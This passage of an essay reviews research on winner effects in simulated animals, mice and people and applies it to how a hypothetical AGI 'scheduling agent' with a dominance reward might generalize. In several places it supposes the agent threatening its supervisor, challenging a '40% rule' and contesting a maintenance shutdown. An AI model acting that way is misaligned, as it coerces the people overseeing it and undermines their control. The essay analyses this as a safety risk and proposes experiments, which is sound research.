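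These models do not specify what a winner has learned. Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, propose that animals use contests as evidence about their own ability. If so, a winner fights more because it thinks it is strong, even if winning is no more attractive than before. Showing the scheduling agent an accurate estimate of its strength could reduce its confidence, though it might make a very capable agent bolder, and it would not reduce a desire to win.

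### From fighting animals to an AGI

In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, selection sets how widely an animal generalizes. An animal that generalizes too much from a win over a weak opponent may get into a damaging fight with a strong one, and Leimar and Bshary cite earlier work in which very strong winner and loser effects slowed or prevented the formation of hierarchies. A neural network has no inherited number that controls generalization, and developers usually want it to learn features that work on new tasks. If an agent generalizes so widely that it threatens too many people, its developers may still find it useful enough to keep. Training will not make it generalize its threats less widely unless they reduce its reward.

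If engineers copied the innate reward that evolved, it might also be too high for a machine. The animals are fairly evenly matched, and the penalty for a fight falls as an animal's advantage grows. With an advantage of 3, far beyond almost any difference in the simulated population, the penalty would be only about 0.05 per round. Even the lowest reward in the table, 0.57, would then make nearly every fight worthwhile. A reward that produces moderate aggression among equals could therefore make an agent constantly aggressive once it became much stronger than everyone else. It would fight more opponents, but its reward per round would still never exceed v.

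Engineers could replace injury with a penalty that doesn't shrink as the agent becomes stronger. For example, the scheduling agent could lose a fixed amount of reward every time it made a threat. If the penalty were larger than the reward for winning, threats would become unattractive against any opponent, at least while the agent couldn't interfere with the penalty. If it were smaller, the agent would learn to threaten only those likely to give way, much as the animals do, and these might include the supervisor.

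The animals also learn for only one season. Their offspring inherit the reward and the degree of generalization but none of their parents' learned preferences, so each generation has to learn again whom it can beat. Developers, however, can copy a trained AGI with all its learned values, so a copy could start with the confidence that the original gained from experience and go on to win more contests.

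Most importantly, the animals generalize from one opponent to another but not from one kind of action to another, because they can only be aggressive or submissive. The simulations provide evidence about whether wins over rival programs would make the scheduling agent more aggressive towards the supplier's agent. They provide much less evidence about the supervisor, whose authority has no counterpart among the animals, and none about the 40% rule.

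The second study does include another way to dominate. Once a hierarchy exists, high-ranking animals can interfere with the reproduction of those below them, for instance by chasing them away from mates or food. This interference evolved to a strength of about 0.02 under global competition and more than 6.5 under fully local competition, where it removed most of the subordinates' contested opportunities. It almost disappeared when the researchers increased the penalty for interfering and made interference less effective.

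But interference is a separate inherited trait, and the animals don't learn it. Winning many fights doesn't make an animal value interference more. Selection links winning and interference because both can increase an animal's share of offspring. A test of whether the value of winning spreads to new kinds of domination would have to let the animals learn the value of interference and give interference some features in common with fighting. Leimar and Bshary have published their code, so someone could try this without building a new simulation.

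## Animal experiments on winning and the appeal of fighting

Unlike Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals, laboratory mice compete in many ways. They push each other out of tubes, keep each other away from a water spout, and compete for the only warm corner of a cold cage. An experimenter can let a mouse win one of these contests and then test it in another.

If it does better, there are at least five possible reasons. The mouse may value contests more than it did, which is the change people would fear in the scheduling agent. It may have concluded that it is strong. Its hormones may have changed, or it may have become more skilful with practice. Or the mouse may be the same as before, and its opponents have learned to give way. A different test would detect each of these:

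| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The winner values fighting more | It works harder for access to an opponent it is certain to beat |
| The winner thinks it is stronger | It picks more fights when the outcome is uncertain, but works no harder for a certain win |
| The winner's hormones have changed | Blocking the hormone removes the effect, and giving it to a mouse that hasn't won reproduces the effect |
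| The winner is more skilful | It wins more of its fights but doesn't start more of them |
| Opponents have learned to retreat | The winner has no advantage over strangers |

Value and confidence are the hardest to tell apart, because an increase in either makes fighting more attractive. Suppose a win is worth 1 to a mouse, a defeat is worth −1, and the mouse expects to win half its fights. A fight is then worth 0 on average, so the mouse has no reason to start one. A few victories might raise its expected chance of winning to 70%, which makes a fight worth 0.4. They might instead leave that expectation at 50% and raise the value of a win to 1.8, which also makes a fight worth 0.4. The mouse would behave the same way in both cases until it met an opponent it couldn't lose to. That fight would be worth 1 to the mouse that had become more confident and 1.8 to the mouse that had come to value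 winning more.

### From the tube to the warm spot

Much of the research on rank in mice uses the tube test, which *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Two mice enter opposite ends of a plastic tube about 30 cm long and 3 cm wide. They can't pass each other, so one has to back out. Researchers match cagemates against each other and rank them by their wins. The test avoids intense fights, and nearly all mice settle into a stable rank.

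In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017) used the tube to study how winning changes the brain. They found neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, whose firing tracked a mouse's moment-to-moment effort. Activating this region made the mouse win at once, and inhibiting it made the mouse lose.

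The effect of winning could also last into later contests. According to *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*, repeated wins in the tube strengthened the connections that carry signals to the prefrontal cortex from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. When Zhou and colleagues used pulses of light to strengthen these connections artificially, a mouse's rank rose, and weakening the connections lowered it.

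The researchers then tested the mice in a contest over warmth, which Choi, Jeong and Koo (2024) describe in *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*. Several cagemates spend 30 minutes on a floor at 0 °C, then move to another cage where the floor is equally cold except for a small spot in one corner at 34 °C. Scientific American reported that mice that had risen in rank in the tube spent more time in the warm corner than they had when they ranked lower, even without brain stimulation during the test. Zhou and colleagues traced this transfer to the same connections between thalamus and cortex.

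Zhou and colleagues changed a mouse's rank in one contest and found that its success in another changed too, so something must have carried over. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the scheduling agent's move from queue disputes to the negotiation with the cloud supplier. It is also better evidence than a correlation between tests. Mice that rank high in the tube usually hold the warm spot too, and Choi and colleagues report the same agreement with a third test, in which mice compete for a dry platform above wet bedding. But a healthy, heavy mouse might win all three without learning anything from them.

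The newly dominant mice probably hadn't acquired a general taste for fighting. According to Scientific American, they did not attack strangers that entered their cage, as more aggressive mice would have done. Zhejiang University's *The Secret of “Winner-Effect” revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017) is therefore a little misleading when it describes "bold alpha mice that almost always prevailed in aggressive social encounters." The mice had become better at pushing past their cagemates, but there is no sign that they had become more violent. A hormonal explanation also looks weak, because the researchers found no change in testosterone after the contests. Body size can't explain the result, because they matched mice of similar sizes.

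The warm-spot result also doesn't show that the mice had come to value winning. Even the lowest-ranked mouse on a freezing floor wants to be warm, so a mouse that rises in rank can get more warmth without enjoying its victories. Since these neurons track effort, winning may have made the mouse more persistent. In the scheduling agent, this would correspond to a change in the actor, which might try harder to get a block of machines even though the critic assigned the machines the same value as before.

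The opponents may have changed too. The mice in the warm-spot test had already met in the tube, so the losers had learned something about the winner. Zheng and colleagues note that mice that lose repeatedly in the tube begin to cope passively. Male mice that become dominant also secrete more of certain proteins that give their urine its smell. This difference appears within a week of the hierarchy forming, so cagemates might be able to smell which mouse has become dominant. Artificially strengthening connections in the winner's brain was enough to raise its rank in the tube, but this doesn't show how much of its later success in the warm corner came from the change in the winner and how much from cagemates giving up. Testing the winner against strangers in the cold cage would separate the two effects.

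Choi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cordero and Sandi in which rodents competed for food on the first day and for water a week later. The researchers switched prizes so that the animals wouldn't simply rebuild their hierarchy from memory of the first test.

Another laboratory has partly replicated the effect of stimulation. In *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, Fetcho, Hall and colleagues (2023) activated the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and mice pushed significantly more often. Low-ranking mice showed only a tendency to rise in rank, so the effect on effort looks firmer than the effect on rank.

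There may also be a limit to how much each win makes the next one easier. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes an experiment in which exciting neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus made subordinate mice compete better but did not change dominant mice. Without such a limit, one might expect the extra input to help dominant mice too. However, a mouse that already wins nearly every match has almost no room to improve, so a test based on wins could miss an increase in how hard it was willing to fight.

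### Working for a chance to attack

*Dopamine modulation of aggression* (Dai and Lin, 2025) describes two ways to test whether mice find fighting itself rewarding. In the first, an aggressive male is given two chambers, and in one of them he repeatedly meets an intruder he can attack, while the other stays empty. Later he prefers the chamber where he fought. In the second, he has to do something unrelated to fighting, such as press a lever, before an opponent appears. Sam Golden and colleagues trained males of the CD-1 strain to press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker mouse. Annegret Falkner and colleagues have also used this kind of task to study how mice seek out fights.

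*A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* describes one version in detail. Each mouse had eight trials a day for 16 days. In each trial, a light came on, and ten seconds later a lever slid into the chamber. If the mouse pressed it, a tone sounded and a door opened for 12 seconds while an experimenter pushed in a subordinate mouse of the same sex. A second lever did nothing, so the researchers could tell whether a mouse wanted the opponent or was just pressing levers.

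A mouse that presses the lever in these conditions gains no food, mate or territory. Its opponent is weaker, so the mouse has little reason to doubt that it will win, but confidence alone can't explain why it wants to fight. Practice at fighting can't explain it either, since pressing a lever takes no fighting skill. Lever-pressing is therefore the best evidence among these experiments that an attack can be a reward in its own right.

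The mouse might also want company of any kind, since researchers usually house aggressive males alone before these tests. Lee, Venniro and colleagues (2024), in *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, note that CD1 females will press a lever for friendly contact with a cagemate. They trained males in the same way, with food as a comparison, to see whether males, which will sometimes press for a fight, would also press for friendly contact. The place-preference test has the same weakness, because the mouse chooses between a chamber where he met another mouse and one where he met nobody. To show that the attack itself attracts him, researchers would have to compare an opponent he can attack with a companion he won't attack.

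Most studies choose aggressive animals in advance, which also makes it hard to tell how common a taste for fighting is. *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, published in May 2026, describes a typical screening. Each male met an intruder for 10 minutes on three consecutive days and counted as aggressive if he attacked at least once. The proportion that passes such a test can depend heavily on the animals' genes. Dai and Lin describe a study of males that had lived alone for four weeks. All 12 normal mice attacked an intruder over three days of tests, but only 3 of 17 littermates that lacked one form of a dopamine receptor did. These tests measured whether mice attacked, not whether they would work for the opportunity to attack.

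If a mouse pressed the lever more each day, that wouldn't show that fighting was becoming more attractive to it. The mouse might enjoy each fight no more than the first, and press more because it was still learning that the lever brings an opponent and what a win is worth.

The number of presses a mouse will make for a single fight would be more informative. If one press always opens the door, a mouse that mildly enjoys fighting and a mouse obsessed with it may behave alike. Lee and colleagues raised the number of presses required for social contact from one to six. Researchers could do the same with mice that have won 5, 20 or 50 fights and see whether those with the most wins will press the most for another. They would also need comparison mice that had fought as often without having to press the lever. The 2026 study includes a similar group, whose meetings with intruders did not depend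 on pressing.

Wanting to fight also depends on partly different brain processes from fighting itself. Golden and colleagues studied the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation and reward, where some neurons carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor and others the D2 type. Both kinds of neuron became active when mice sought fights, but only inhibiting the D1 neurons reduced lever-pressing. In another study that Dai and Lin describe, repeated fights raised the level of ΔFosB, a protein that regulates reward-related behaviour, in the D1 neurons. Altering that level changed how the mice fought but not their preference for the place where they had fought.

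An increase in attacks is therefore a poor measure of how attractive fighting has become. Likewise, if the scheduling agent made threats more often, its developers would still need to find out whether it would give up anything, such as machine time, for the chance to make a threat.

### Dopamine in new and experienced fighters

Dopamine is central to how animals learn from reward, and many of the neurons that release it are in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain. Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues (2021) showed that these neurons promote attacks in mice through their connections to the lateral septum, a region that helps control aggression (*Dopamine promotes aggression in mice via ventral tegmental area to lateral septum*). Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked whether this effect changes as a mouse gains experience (*Experience-dependent dopamine modulation of male aggression*).

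NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* describes an experiment comparing male animals with fewer than three days of fighting experience to males with more than eight. The novices attacked for twice as long when researchers increased the activity of dopamine neurons, and didn't attack at all when researchers suppressed it. Neither change had much effect on the experienced males.

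Dai and colleagues also disabled the gene these neurons need to make dopamine. Males that had never fought before did not attack consistently during eight days of meetings with intruders, while normal males became more aggressive over the same period. Disabling the gene in experienced fighters left them as aggressive as before, so dopamine mattered only while males were becoming fighters.

Earlier drug studies point to the same conclusion. Dai and Lin describe an experiment with haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors. The drug delayed the first attack and reduced the time spent attacking in mice new to fighting, but the same doses had no significant effect in mice that had won 20 daily fights.

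One could read this as reward learning. If someone switched off the scheduling agent's prediction errors after its sixth dispute, it would also keep threatening people, because its critic would already have stored the value of threats.

But Dai and colleagues found a different mechanism in the septum. In a mouse that has never fought, neurons in the upper part of the septum inhibit one another so strongly that signals from the hippocampus, which carry information about other mice, can't reach the regions that promote attack. Dopamine weakens this inhibition, which lets the signals through. With repeated fighting, the inhibition weakens and the signals get through without dopamine's help. The septum also comes to receive less dopamine when an intruder appears, and its neurons respond less to the dopamine they receive.

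So experience seems to reduce an inhibition against fighting, which can happen without fighting becoming more rewarding. Suppose that beating rival agents lowered the scheduling agent's threshold for trying a contest from 0.3 to 0.1. In the worked example, it would then also take on the 40% rule and the maintenance shutdown, although neither had become more attractive. This extrapolates a long way from mice attacking other male mice, and a programmer would have to build in a threshold that falls with experience. But such a threshold would let dominating behaviour spread even if the agent's critic worked perfectly.

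The normal males' aggression also seems to have reached a limit. It rose during the first days and then stayed consistently high. This fits a fixed reward for fighting, or a brake that can only come off once, but not the idea that every victory adds as much as the last. However, a mouse has only so much time to attack one intruder in a short test, so its behaviour could level off even if its appetite for fighting kept growing. NYU Langone reports that mice start more fights the more they win, which at least shows that experience affects whether mice start fights as well as whether they win them.

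Signals elsewhere in the brain look more like reward. In the core of the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when another mouse attacks and defeats it. Dai and Lin conclude that the signal records whether a social experience was good or bad. It might be a prediction error, an innate reward or a mixture of the two. To distinguish them, researchers could measure the signal as a mouse wins many fights in a row against similar opponents. A prediction error should shrink as the mouse comes to expect each win, while an innate reward should not.

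However, this signal may not reinforce particular actions. Willmore and colleagues stimulated the dopamine connections to this region in mice that were losing fights. The mice became more likely to fight back, but it made no difference whether the stimulation coincided with fighting or with defeat. If dopamine had rewarded fighting back, the timing should have mattered. The dopamine may instead have changed the mouse's general attitude to that opponent. There is also little direct evidence that dopamine in this region makes mice attack.

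The best evidence linking reward to the winner effect comes from a drug that blocks D1 dopamine receptors. Dai and Lin report that it stopped animals from working for the chance to fight and, in separate research, prevented the rise in aggression that normally follows winning. The second result would be surprising if winners fought more only because they had become more skilful, since the drug interferes with the motivation to seek fights. It is easier to reconcile with the view that winners have become more confident, because an animal might need dopamine to learn that it is strong as well as to learn that winning is pleasant.

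### Familiar opponents and home territory

A mouse may learn something about one particular opponent that it doesn't apply to others. Fetcho and colleagues recorded a pathway from another part of the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens during tube tests. Activity in the pathway rose when a subordinate mouse pushed a higher-ranking cagemate, but not when a dominant mouse pushed a subordinate one. This difference disappeared when the researchers matched dominant mice with subordinate strangers, so the pathway seems to respond to a relationship the mice have learned rather than to strength or rank in general.

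Suppressing the pathway made subordinates push their dominant cagemates less often, but it didn't change who won or significantly affect how often they pushed strangers. The evidence about strangers is limited, because three of the eight subordinates whose brain activity the researchers recorded never pushed a stranger, and the other five did so only 13 times in total. Still, the result fits Leimar and Bshary's simulations, in which animals usually evolved to learn much more about individual opponents than about opponents in general.

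The effect of winning can also depend on where the animal wins. Fuxjager, Marler and colleagues (2010), in *Winning territorial disputes selectively enhances androgen sensitivity in neural pathways related to motivation and social aggression*, studied California mice, whose males defend territories. Males became more likely to win later fights after winning in their home territory, but not after winning in unfamiliar places. Wins in either place increased androgen receptors, which let cells respond to testosterone and similar hormones, in a brain region that controls social aggression. Only wins at home increased these receptors in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area.

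Neither fighting practice nor confidence easily explains this pattern. Males get practice wherever they win, and if residents normally have an advantage, a win away from home should be better evidence of strength than a home win and so raise confidence more. The location of the receptors suggests that home wins may change motivation as well as ability, but the study didn't measure how much the mice enjoyed winning or how hard they would work for another fight. Hormones and learned value may not be competing explanations, because a hormone could act by making the brain's reward system respond more strongly to victory.

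Fighting can appeal to animals even away from home. In the lever-pressing experiments, males first attack intruders in their own cages and later press for opponents in an unfamiliar chamber. But they also fight in that chamber and come to associate it with reward, so we can learn little from their pressing about how attractive the chamber was before the first fight there.

The effect of dopamine neuron activity also depends on the kind of aggression. Dai and colleagues increased this activity in mothers, which attack intruders to defend their young, and found that aggression changed little or fell. Choi and colleagues describe a mismatch between aggression and rank. Stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area makes mice more aggressive, yet silencing the whole area with drugs raises their rank. The area also contains other types of neuron, so the two results may be compatible,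 but they are a reason not to treat fighting and high rank as one trait.

Natural selection would have favoured keeping some of these behaviours separate, because a mother attacking to protect her young faces a different problem from a male competing for territory. An AGI's critic need not separate them, so the narrowness of winner effects in mice is weak evidence that the scheduling agent would be domineering only towards rival agents. The narrowness does show that a brain can learn from victory without becoming more domineering in every setting.

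Long success may also make a defeat harder to bear. Zheng and colleagues describe studies in which dominant mice began to avoid others after repeated attacks by a stronger mouse, while subordinates were largely unaffected. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, by contrast, early wins made animals take longer to give up. The mouse researchers suggest that losing status is especially stressful, but an experiment with stress that didn't involve other mice suggests that high-ranking animals may be more vulnerable in general. If the stress of losing status is the cause, a serious defeat could interrupt a winner's escalation more abruptly than a gradual fall in learned value would.

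Researchers could test for the spread of value more directly by combining methods they already use. They would let a mouse win repeatedly in the tube, then put it in a cold cage with strangers and record the first minutes, before it had won anything there. For comparison, other mice would win in a different place or spend the same time in the tube without an opponent. Afterwards, each mouse could press a lever for access to a weaker rival, with each meeting requiring more presses than the last. A mouse that did well against the strangers but didn't press more than the comparison mice would probably have become more persistent or more confident. If it also pressed more than they did, winning in the tube would have made a different kind of victory more attractive.

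## Studies of people who have won

Unlike mice, people can report what they expect from a contest, so experiments on people should make it easier to tell confidence from a liking for winning. Researchers can also secretly decide who wins, then watch how the winners behave in a different task. But a typical experiment is one short contest for a small prize, such as a pair of earbuds.

### Learning who is stronger

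Ligneul, Obeso and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical Representation of Dominance Relationships in the Human Rostromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned people's brains during a competitive game against three opponents of different skill. Ligneul, Girard and Dreher (2017), in *Social brains and divides*, describe what seems to be the same experiment in more detail. In each round, 28 men judged which way a set of arrows mostly pointed, as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers fixed the results so that each man beat the weakest opponent in about 63% of rounds, the middle one in 51% and the strongest in 37%. Afterwards, the men's estimates of their win rates averaged 66%, 51% and 38%.

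The researchers think people learn these differences from prediction errors, much as the scheduling agent's critic learns values. Janet, Ligneul and colleagues (2022), in *Regulation of social hierarchy learning by serotonin transporter availability*, used a version of the model that keeps one number, S, for each opponent:

S ← S + α × (result − S)

Suppose a win counts as 1, a defeat as 0, and S starts at 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.38, the average in that study, one win raises S to 0.69 and a second raises it to 0.81. A defeat then brings it back to 0.50. Beating one opponent doesn't change S for the others, so this learner is like one of Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals with generalization set to 0.

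S therefore describes the standing of a particular opponent. A win counts as 1 whether it is the first or the hundredth, and nothing in the model represents a growing pleasure in winning. In the 2016 experiment, activity in the rostromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked opponents' standing, while two other regions responded to the victories and defeats themselves. If the scheduling agent learned only in this way, it would know after six disputes that one rival backs down, but it would have no new reason to want its supervisor to back down.

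People do seem to like winning a little for its own sake. The 30 men whom Janet and colleagues analysed earned no money for beating an opponent, but when they could choose between two of the three opponents, they chose the weakest most often, in 40% of rounds, against 30% for the middle one and 29% for the strongest. This preference was weaker than in a similar task with slot machines, where they chose the best machine 48% of the time and the worst 18%. Some men also turned to stronger opponents as the game went on, mainly those with less of a protein that transports serotonin in one part of the brainstem. Easy wins might have become dull for them, as in Byrnes's account of admirers who are too easy to please, but the result comes from splitting 30 men into two groups, and the statistical evidence is modest.

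In a second experiment, Ligneul and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp above the rostromedial prefrontal cortex. The current made victories count for more, relative to defeats, when participants learned who was dominant. It had no such effect on choices that involved money but no competitive feedback. If the learning rate for wins were twice the rate for defeats, S would settle around 0.67 instead of 0.5 against an evenly matched opponent. A person who learned this way would start fights because she overrated her chances, even if she enjoyed victory no more than before.

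It is uncertain whether people learn rank from prediction errors. *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* (2016) reports that a Bayesian model, which treats each result as evidence of how powerful someone is, explained behaviour and brain activity better than a reinforcement learning model based on chess ratings. But this model also describes how people learn who has power, not how they come to like using it.

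*Social brains and divides* separately measures liking for hierarchy with a questionnaire on "social dominance orientation", which is how far people approve of some groups standing above others. Men who remembered a larger gap between the weak and strong opponents did not score significantly higher on it (the correlation was 0.17). With 28 men this is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone can learn a hierarchy well without liking hierarchies.

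Ligneul and colleagues also speculate that sensitivity to rank and the desire to strengthen hierarchies "may thus reinforce each other" until rank becomes extremely salient to a person, which would be a form of compounding. However, they measured each man's attitudes only once, so they couldn't see whether they grew. If such a loop exists, victories may not drive it, because the men with higher scores had stronger brain responses to the face of the opponent who usually beat them, but not to the face of the one they usually beat.

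### Deciding at random who wins

In professional men's tennis, a player who wins a close tie-break is more likely to win another set than a similarly ranked player who loses one. In *Winner and loser effects in humans*, Smith and Dukas (2024) point out that the winner may simply have been playing better that day because he had slept or trained well, so they randomly assigned people to win or lose.

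In the first experiment, 219 students played two rounds of the shooting game Overwatch. They thought they were playing against other participants in the building, but their opponents were computer programs. Assigned winners faced an easy opponent in the first round, and assigned losers faced a hard one. The average winner finished that round about 21 eliminations ahead, and the average loser about 20 behind. Everyone then faced a moderately difficult opponent, whose strength depended only on the student's previous experience with such games. The assigned winners did significantly better in this round than the assigned losers.

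In the second experiment, 166 people answered questions about easy or difficult texts. Those with easy texts were told that they were in the top tenth of test takers, and those with difficult texts that they were in the bottom tenth. Everyone then took the same second test, and the people who had been told they scored high again did better. The effects were about equally large in men and women, although earlier studies of tennis and judo had found them only in men.

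The paper gives effect sizes of d = 0.25 for the game and 0.16 for the reading test, where d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The usual formula for two groups of equal size, applied to the paper's test statistics, gives values about twice as large, roughly 0.5 and 0.33. Even with a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen winner would outscore a randomly chosen loser only about 64% of the time.

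Both experiments lacked a comparison group that had neither won nor lost, so the whole difference could come from discouraged losers. They also measured how well people performed but not whether they wanted another contest. Of the explanations for the winner effect in mice, confidence, persistence and practice fit these results as well as a stronger liking for victory does.

Aggression is closer to what people fear from a dominance reward. *Winning makes people more aggressive toward the defeated* (Medical Xpress, 2012) describes Ohio State University research on how winners treat people they have just beaten. One of the researchers said the next step was to find out whether winners are more aggressive towards everyone or only towards those they defeated. The 2012 result is therefore evidence about aggression after winning, but not about whether that aggression spreads, as it would if the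 scheduling agent went from bullying one old rival to threatening the cloud supplier.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of winning spread to a different kind of situation. *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption* reports that winning or losing a Tetris contest affected people's interest in high-status products and their demands in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The researchers suggest that winners may have felt they deserved the products and a fair share of the money. But refusing an unfair offer is a way of standing up for oneself, which is quite different from dominating someone else.

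### Testosterone

According to the biosocial model of status, winning raises testosterone relative to losing, and the extra testosterone promotes the competitive and aggressive behaviour a winner needs to defend a new position. If that behaviour led to more wins, the cycle could repeat even if the learned value of winning stayed the same.

The first step in this loop has some support. Smith and Dukas cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues, in which testosterone rose more after winning than after losing in both men and women. They add that results have varied a lot between studies. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, researchers decided which of about 55 people would win. Testosterone rose by 3.4% in winners, with a standard error of 3.1, and fell by 7% in losers, with a standard error of 2.7. Most of the gap came from the losers, and the winners' rise could easily be due to chance.

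In other experiments, testosterone did not rise more in winners than in losers overall. In *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity*, a study of about 20 men, it rose in the losers and hardly changed in the winners. In *Threat perception and familiarity moderate the androgen response to competition in women*, which had fewer than 20 participants, it rose only in the losers. *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition* reports no overall effect of winning, only one that depended on people's initial level of the stress hormone cortisol.

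Some of this variation may depend on whether people compete alone or in a team. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* reports that testosterone rose in men who won as individuals but fell in men who won as a team. Women showed the opposite pattern. If winning generally raised testosterone, and testosterone then led to more winning, the effect should not reverse when a man has teammates.

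The second step, from testosterone to domination, is also doubtful. Wu, Blue and Clark (2017), in a commentary on cheating research, cite an experiment in which testosterone made men more aggressive when provoked but more generous when unprovoked. *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males* found that participants were more aggressive after losing a round than after winning one, but every loss came with a provocation, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of losing from that of being provoked.

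An AGI would have such a loop only if its programmers wrote one, perhaps as a variable that rises after each win and makes the agent more ready to compete.

### Cheating after a win

The broadest claim about human winners comes from *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016), which reported that people who had won a contest went on to steal money from someone else in an unrelated game. If so, winning would affect behaviour even where there is no contest and nobody to intimidate, which makes the stealing a better parallel to the scheduling agent's 40% rule than anything in the experiments on mice.

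Pairs of students first competed on a test of perception. Half of the students then rolled two dice under a cup and looked at them through a hole. Nobody else could see the dice. The students who rolled took one Israeli shekel per spot from a packet of 12 and left the rest for a student who hadn't rolled. Honest players would take about 7 shekels on average. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The Science Behind Dishonesty*, winners took an average of almost 9 and losers about 6.5.

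In later versions, remembering a past victory also led to higher claims, but winning by luck or reaching a personal goal did not. Schurr and Ritov concluded that the effect requires outperforming someone else, and suggested that doing so makes people feel entitled. People who remembered winning did feel more entitled, but as Wu and colleagues note, Schurr and Ritov never tested whether entitlement led to the cheating. Wu and colleagues propose testosterone as an alternative explanation, but they didn't test that either.

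*Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) criticises the original experiments as far too small. Only 23 people rolled dice in the baseline group, which was supposed to show how people behave without a prior contest. Such a group would need 199 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a small amount of cheating. Schurr and Ritov didn't assign people at random between this group and the contests. A difference between winners and losers could also mean that losing made people more honest.

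Colman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 259 British students, whom they assigned at random to win, lose or do the perception test alone. They fixed the result by pairing each student with a trained accomplice who scored either zero or full marks. In the dice game, each spot was worth 25 pence, and an honest player would take 175 pence on average.

| Group | Average taken | Equivalent in spots |
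|---|---|---|
| Winners | 213p | 8.5 |
| Losers | 204p | 8.1 |
| No contest | 203p | 8.1 |

All three groups claimed more than chance would explain, but chance could easily explain the differences between them (p = 0.58). The British winners claimed nearly as much as the Israeli ones. The results differ mainly for the other participants, who were honest in the original experiment but cheated in the replication.

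The replication doesn't rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between winners and losers, calculated from the averages and their spread, runs from about −13 to 30 pence. The original difference of about 2.5 spots would equal more than 60 pence, so an effect that large is very unlikely in this setting.

In a second experiment, held online, 275 students each tossed their own coin ten times, with a chance of winning £5 for each head they reported. Winners reported 5.73 heads on average and losers 5.68. Students who hadn't competed reported 5.88 if unclaimed money went to another person and 5.31 if it didn't. These differences weren't significant. Winners didn't feel significantly more entitled, confident or lucky than the others, and their average entitlement score was the lowest of the four groups. Colman and colleagues concede that their entitlement questionnaire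 measures a lasting trait, which one small win might not change.

They also mention a difference that might explain why the replications didn't find the original effect. In Israel, the leftover money went to students who hadn't played the dice game, and winners may have thought those students deserved it less. In the replications, participants could believe that the other person was taking part as fully as they were. If this difference is the explanation, winning makes people cheat only certain victims, a much narrower effect than Schurr and Ritov claimed. The best current evidence therefore gives little reason to think that winning one contest makes people generally dishonest.

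### From one contest to years of success

A small effect after one contest is hard to extrapolate. In the textbook model with a learning rate of 0.1, the first win produces only a tenth of the eventual change, so an effect too small to detect after one contest might be substantial after fifty. It might equally be gone by the next morning. These experiments don't show which, because participants usually did the second task within minutes of the first. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* used a slightly longer competition, with two contests in a row against the same competitor.

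The participants were also mostly students aged about 20, who had already won and lost many games and arguments. If their brains had learned the value of winning from prediction errors, one more victory over a stranger should hardly have changed it. A newly trained AGI would have no such history, so its first few wins could have a much larger effect.

Politicians and executives who have been winning for decades aren't a random sample, so finding that many of them are domineering wouldn't by itself show that winning changed them. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, list the abuse of power by leaders among the things that winner effects might help explain, but selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose a fifth of 1,000 junior managers are domineering, and no manager's personality ever changes. In each of five rounds of promotion, a domineering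 manager has a 60% chance of advancing and any other manager has a 40% chance. About 24 people reach the top, and 16 of them are domineering. An observer who compared that two-thirds with the original fifth might conclude that success had made them domineering.

Following the same people over time would show whether they change, but not why. A manager who bullies people only after her promotion may have always wanted to but feared the consequences. Power also changes how others behave towards her, for instance by attracting flatterers. A humble leader, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Byrnes's dialogue, does not show that winning is harmless either, since he may have been unusually humble to begin with.

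Very close elections offer a better comparison, because candidates who barely win and candidates who barely lose should be similar on average. Smith and Dukas's objection to the tennis study is also weaker over a longer period, since a good night's sleep might explain how someone plays in the next set but not how they behave over the next ten years. But election winners also get an office. To separate the effect of winning from the effect of holding office, researchers could compare people who won a position in a contest with people who received the same position by lot.

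Selection could also make AGIs more domineering without any of them learning from winning. If a company tests 1,000 negotiating agents and keeps copying the ones that win the most concessions, it may end up with mostly domineering agents, even if it stopped each agent's learning before the first negotiation.

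## Experiments on artificial agents

No published experiment seems to have given an artificial agent an explicit dominance reward and a critic that generalizes, then measured the value the critic assigns to kinds of contest the agent has never entered. Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could train some agents in a simple contest with an extra reward whenever an opponent gives way, and train comparison agents with an equal reward for something harmless, such as sharing. They would then stop training and check what each critic predicts for a new opponent, a bargaining game and an obstacle with no opponent to give way. They could read each prediction directly as a number instead of inferring it from lever presses, as in animal experiments. They could then resume training, with no reward in the new situations, and see whether the extra value faded.

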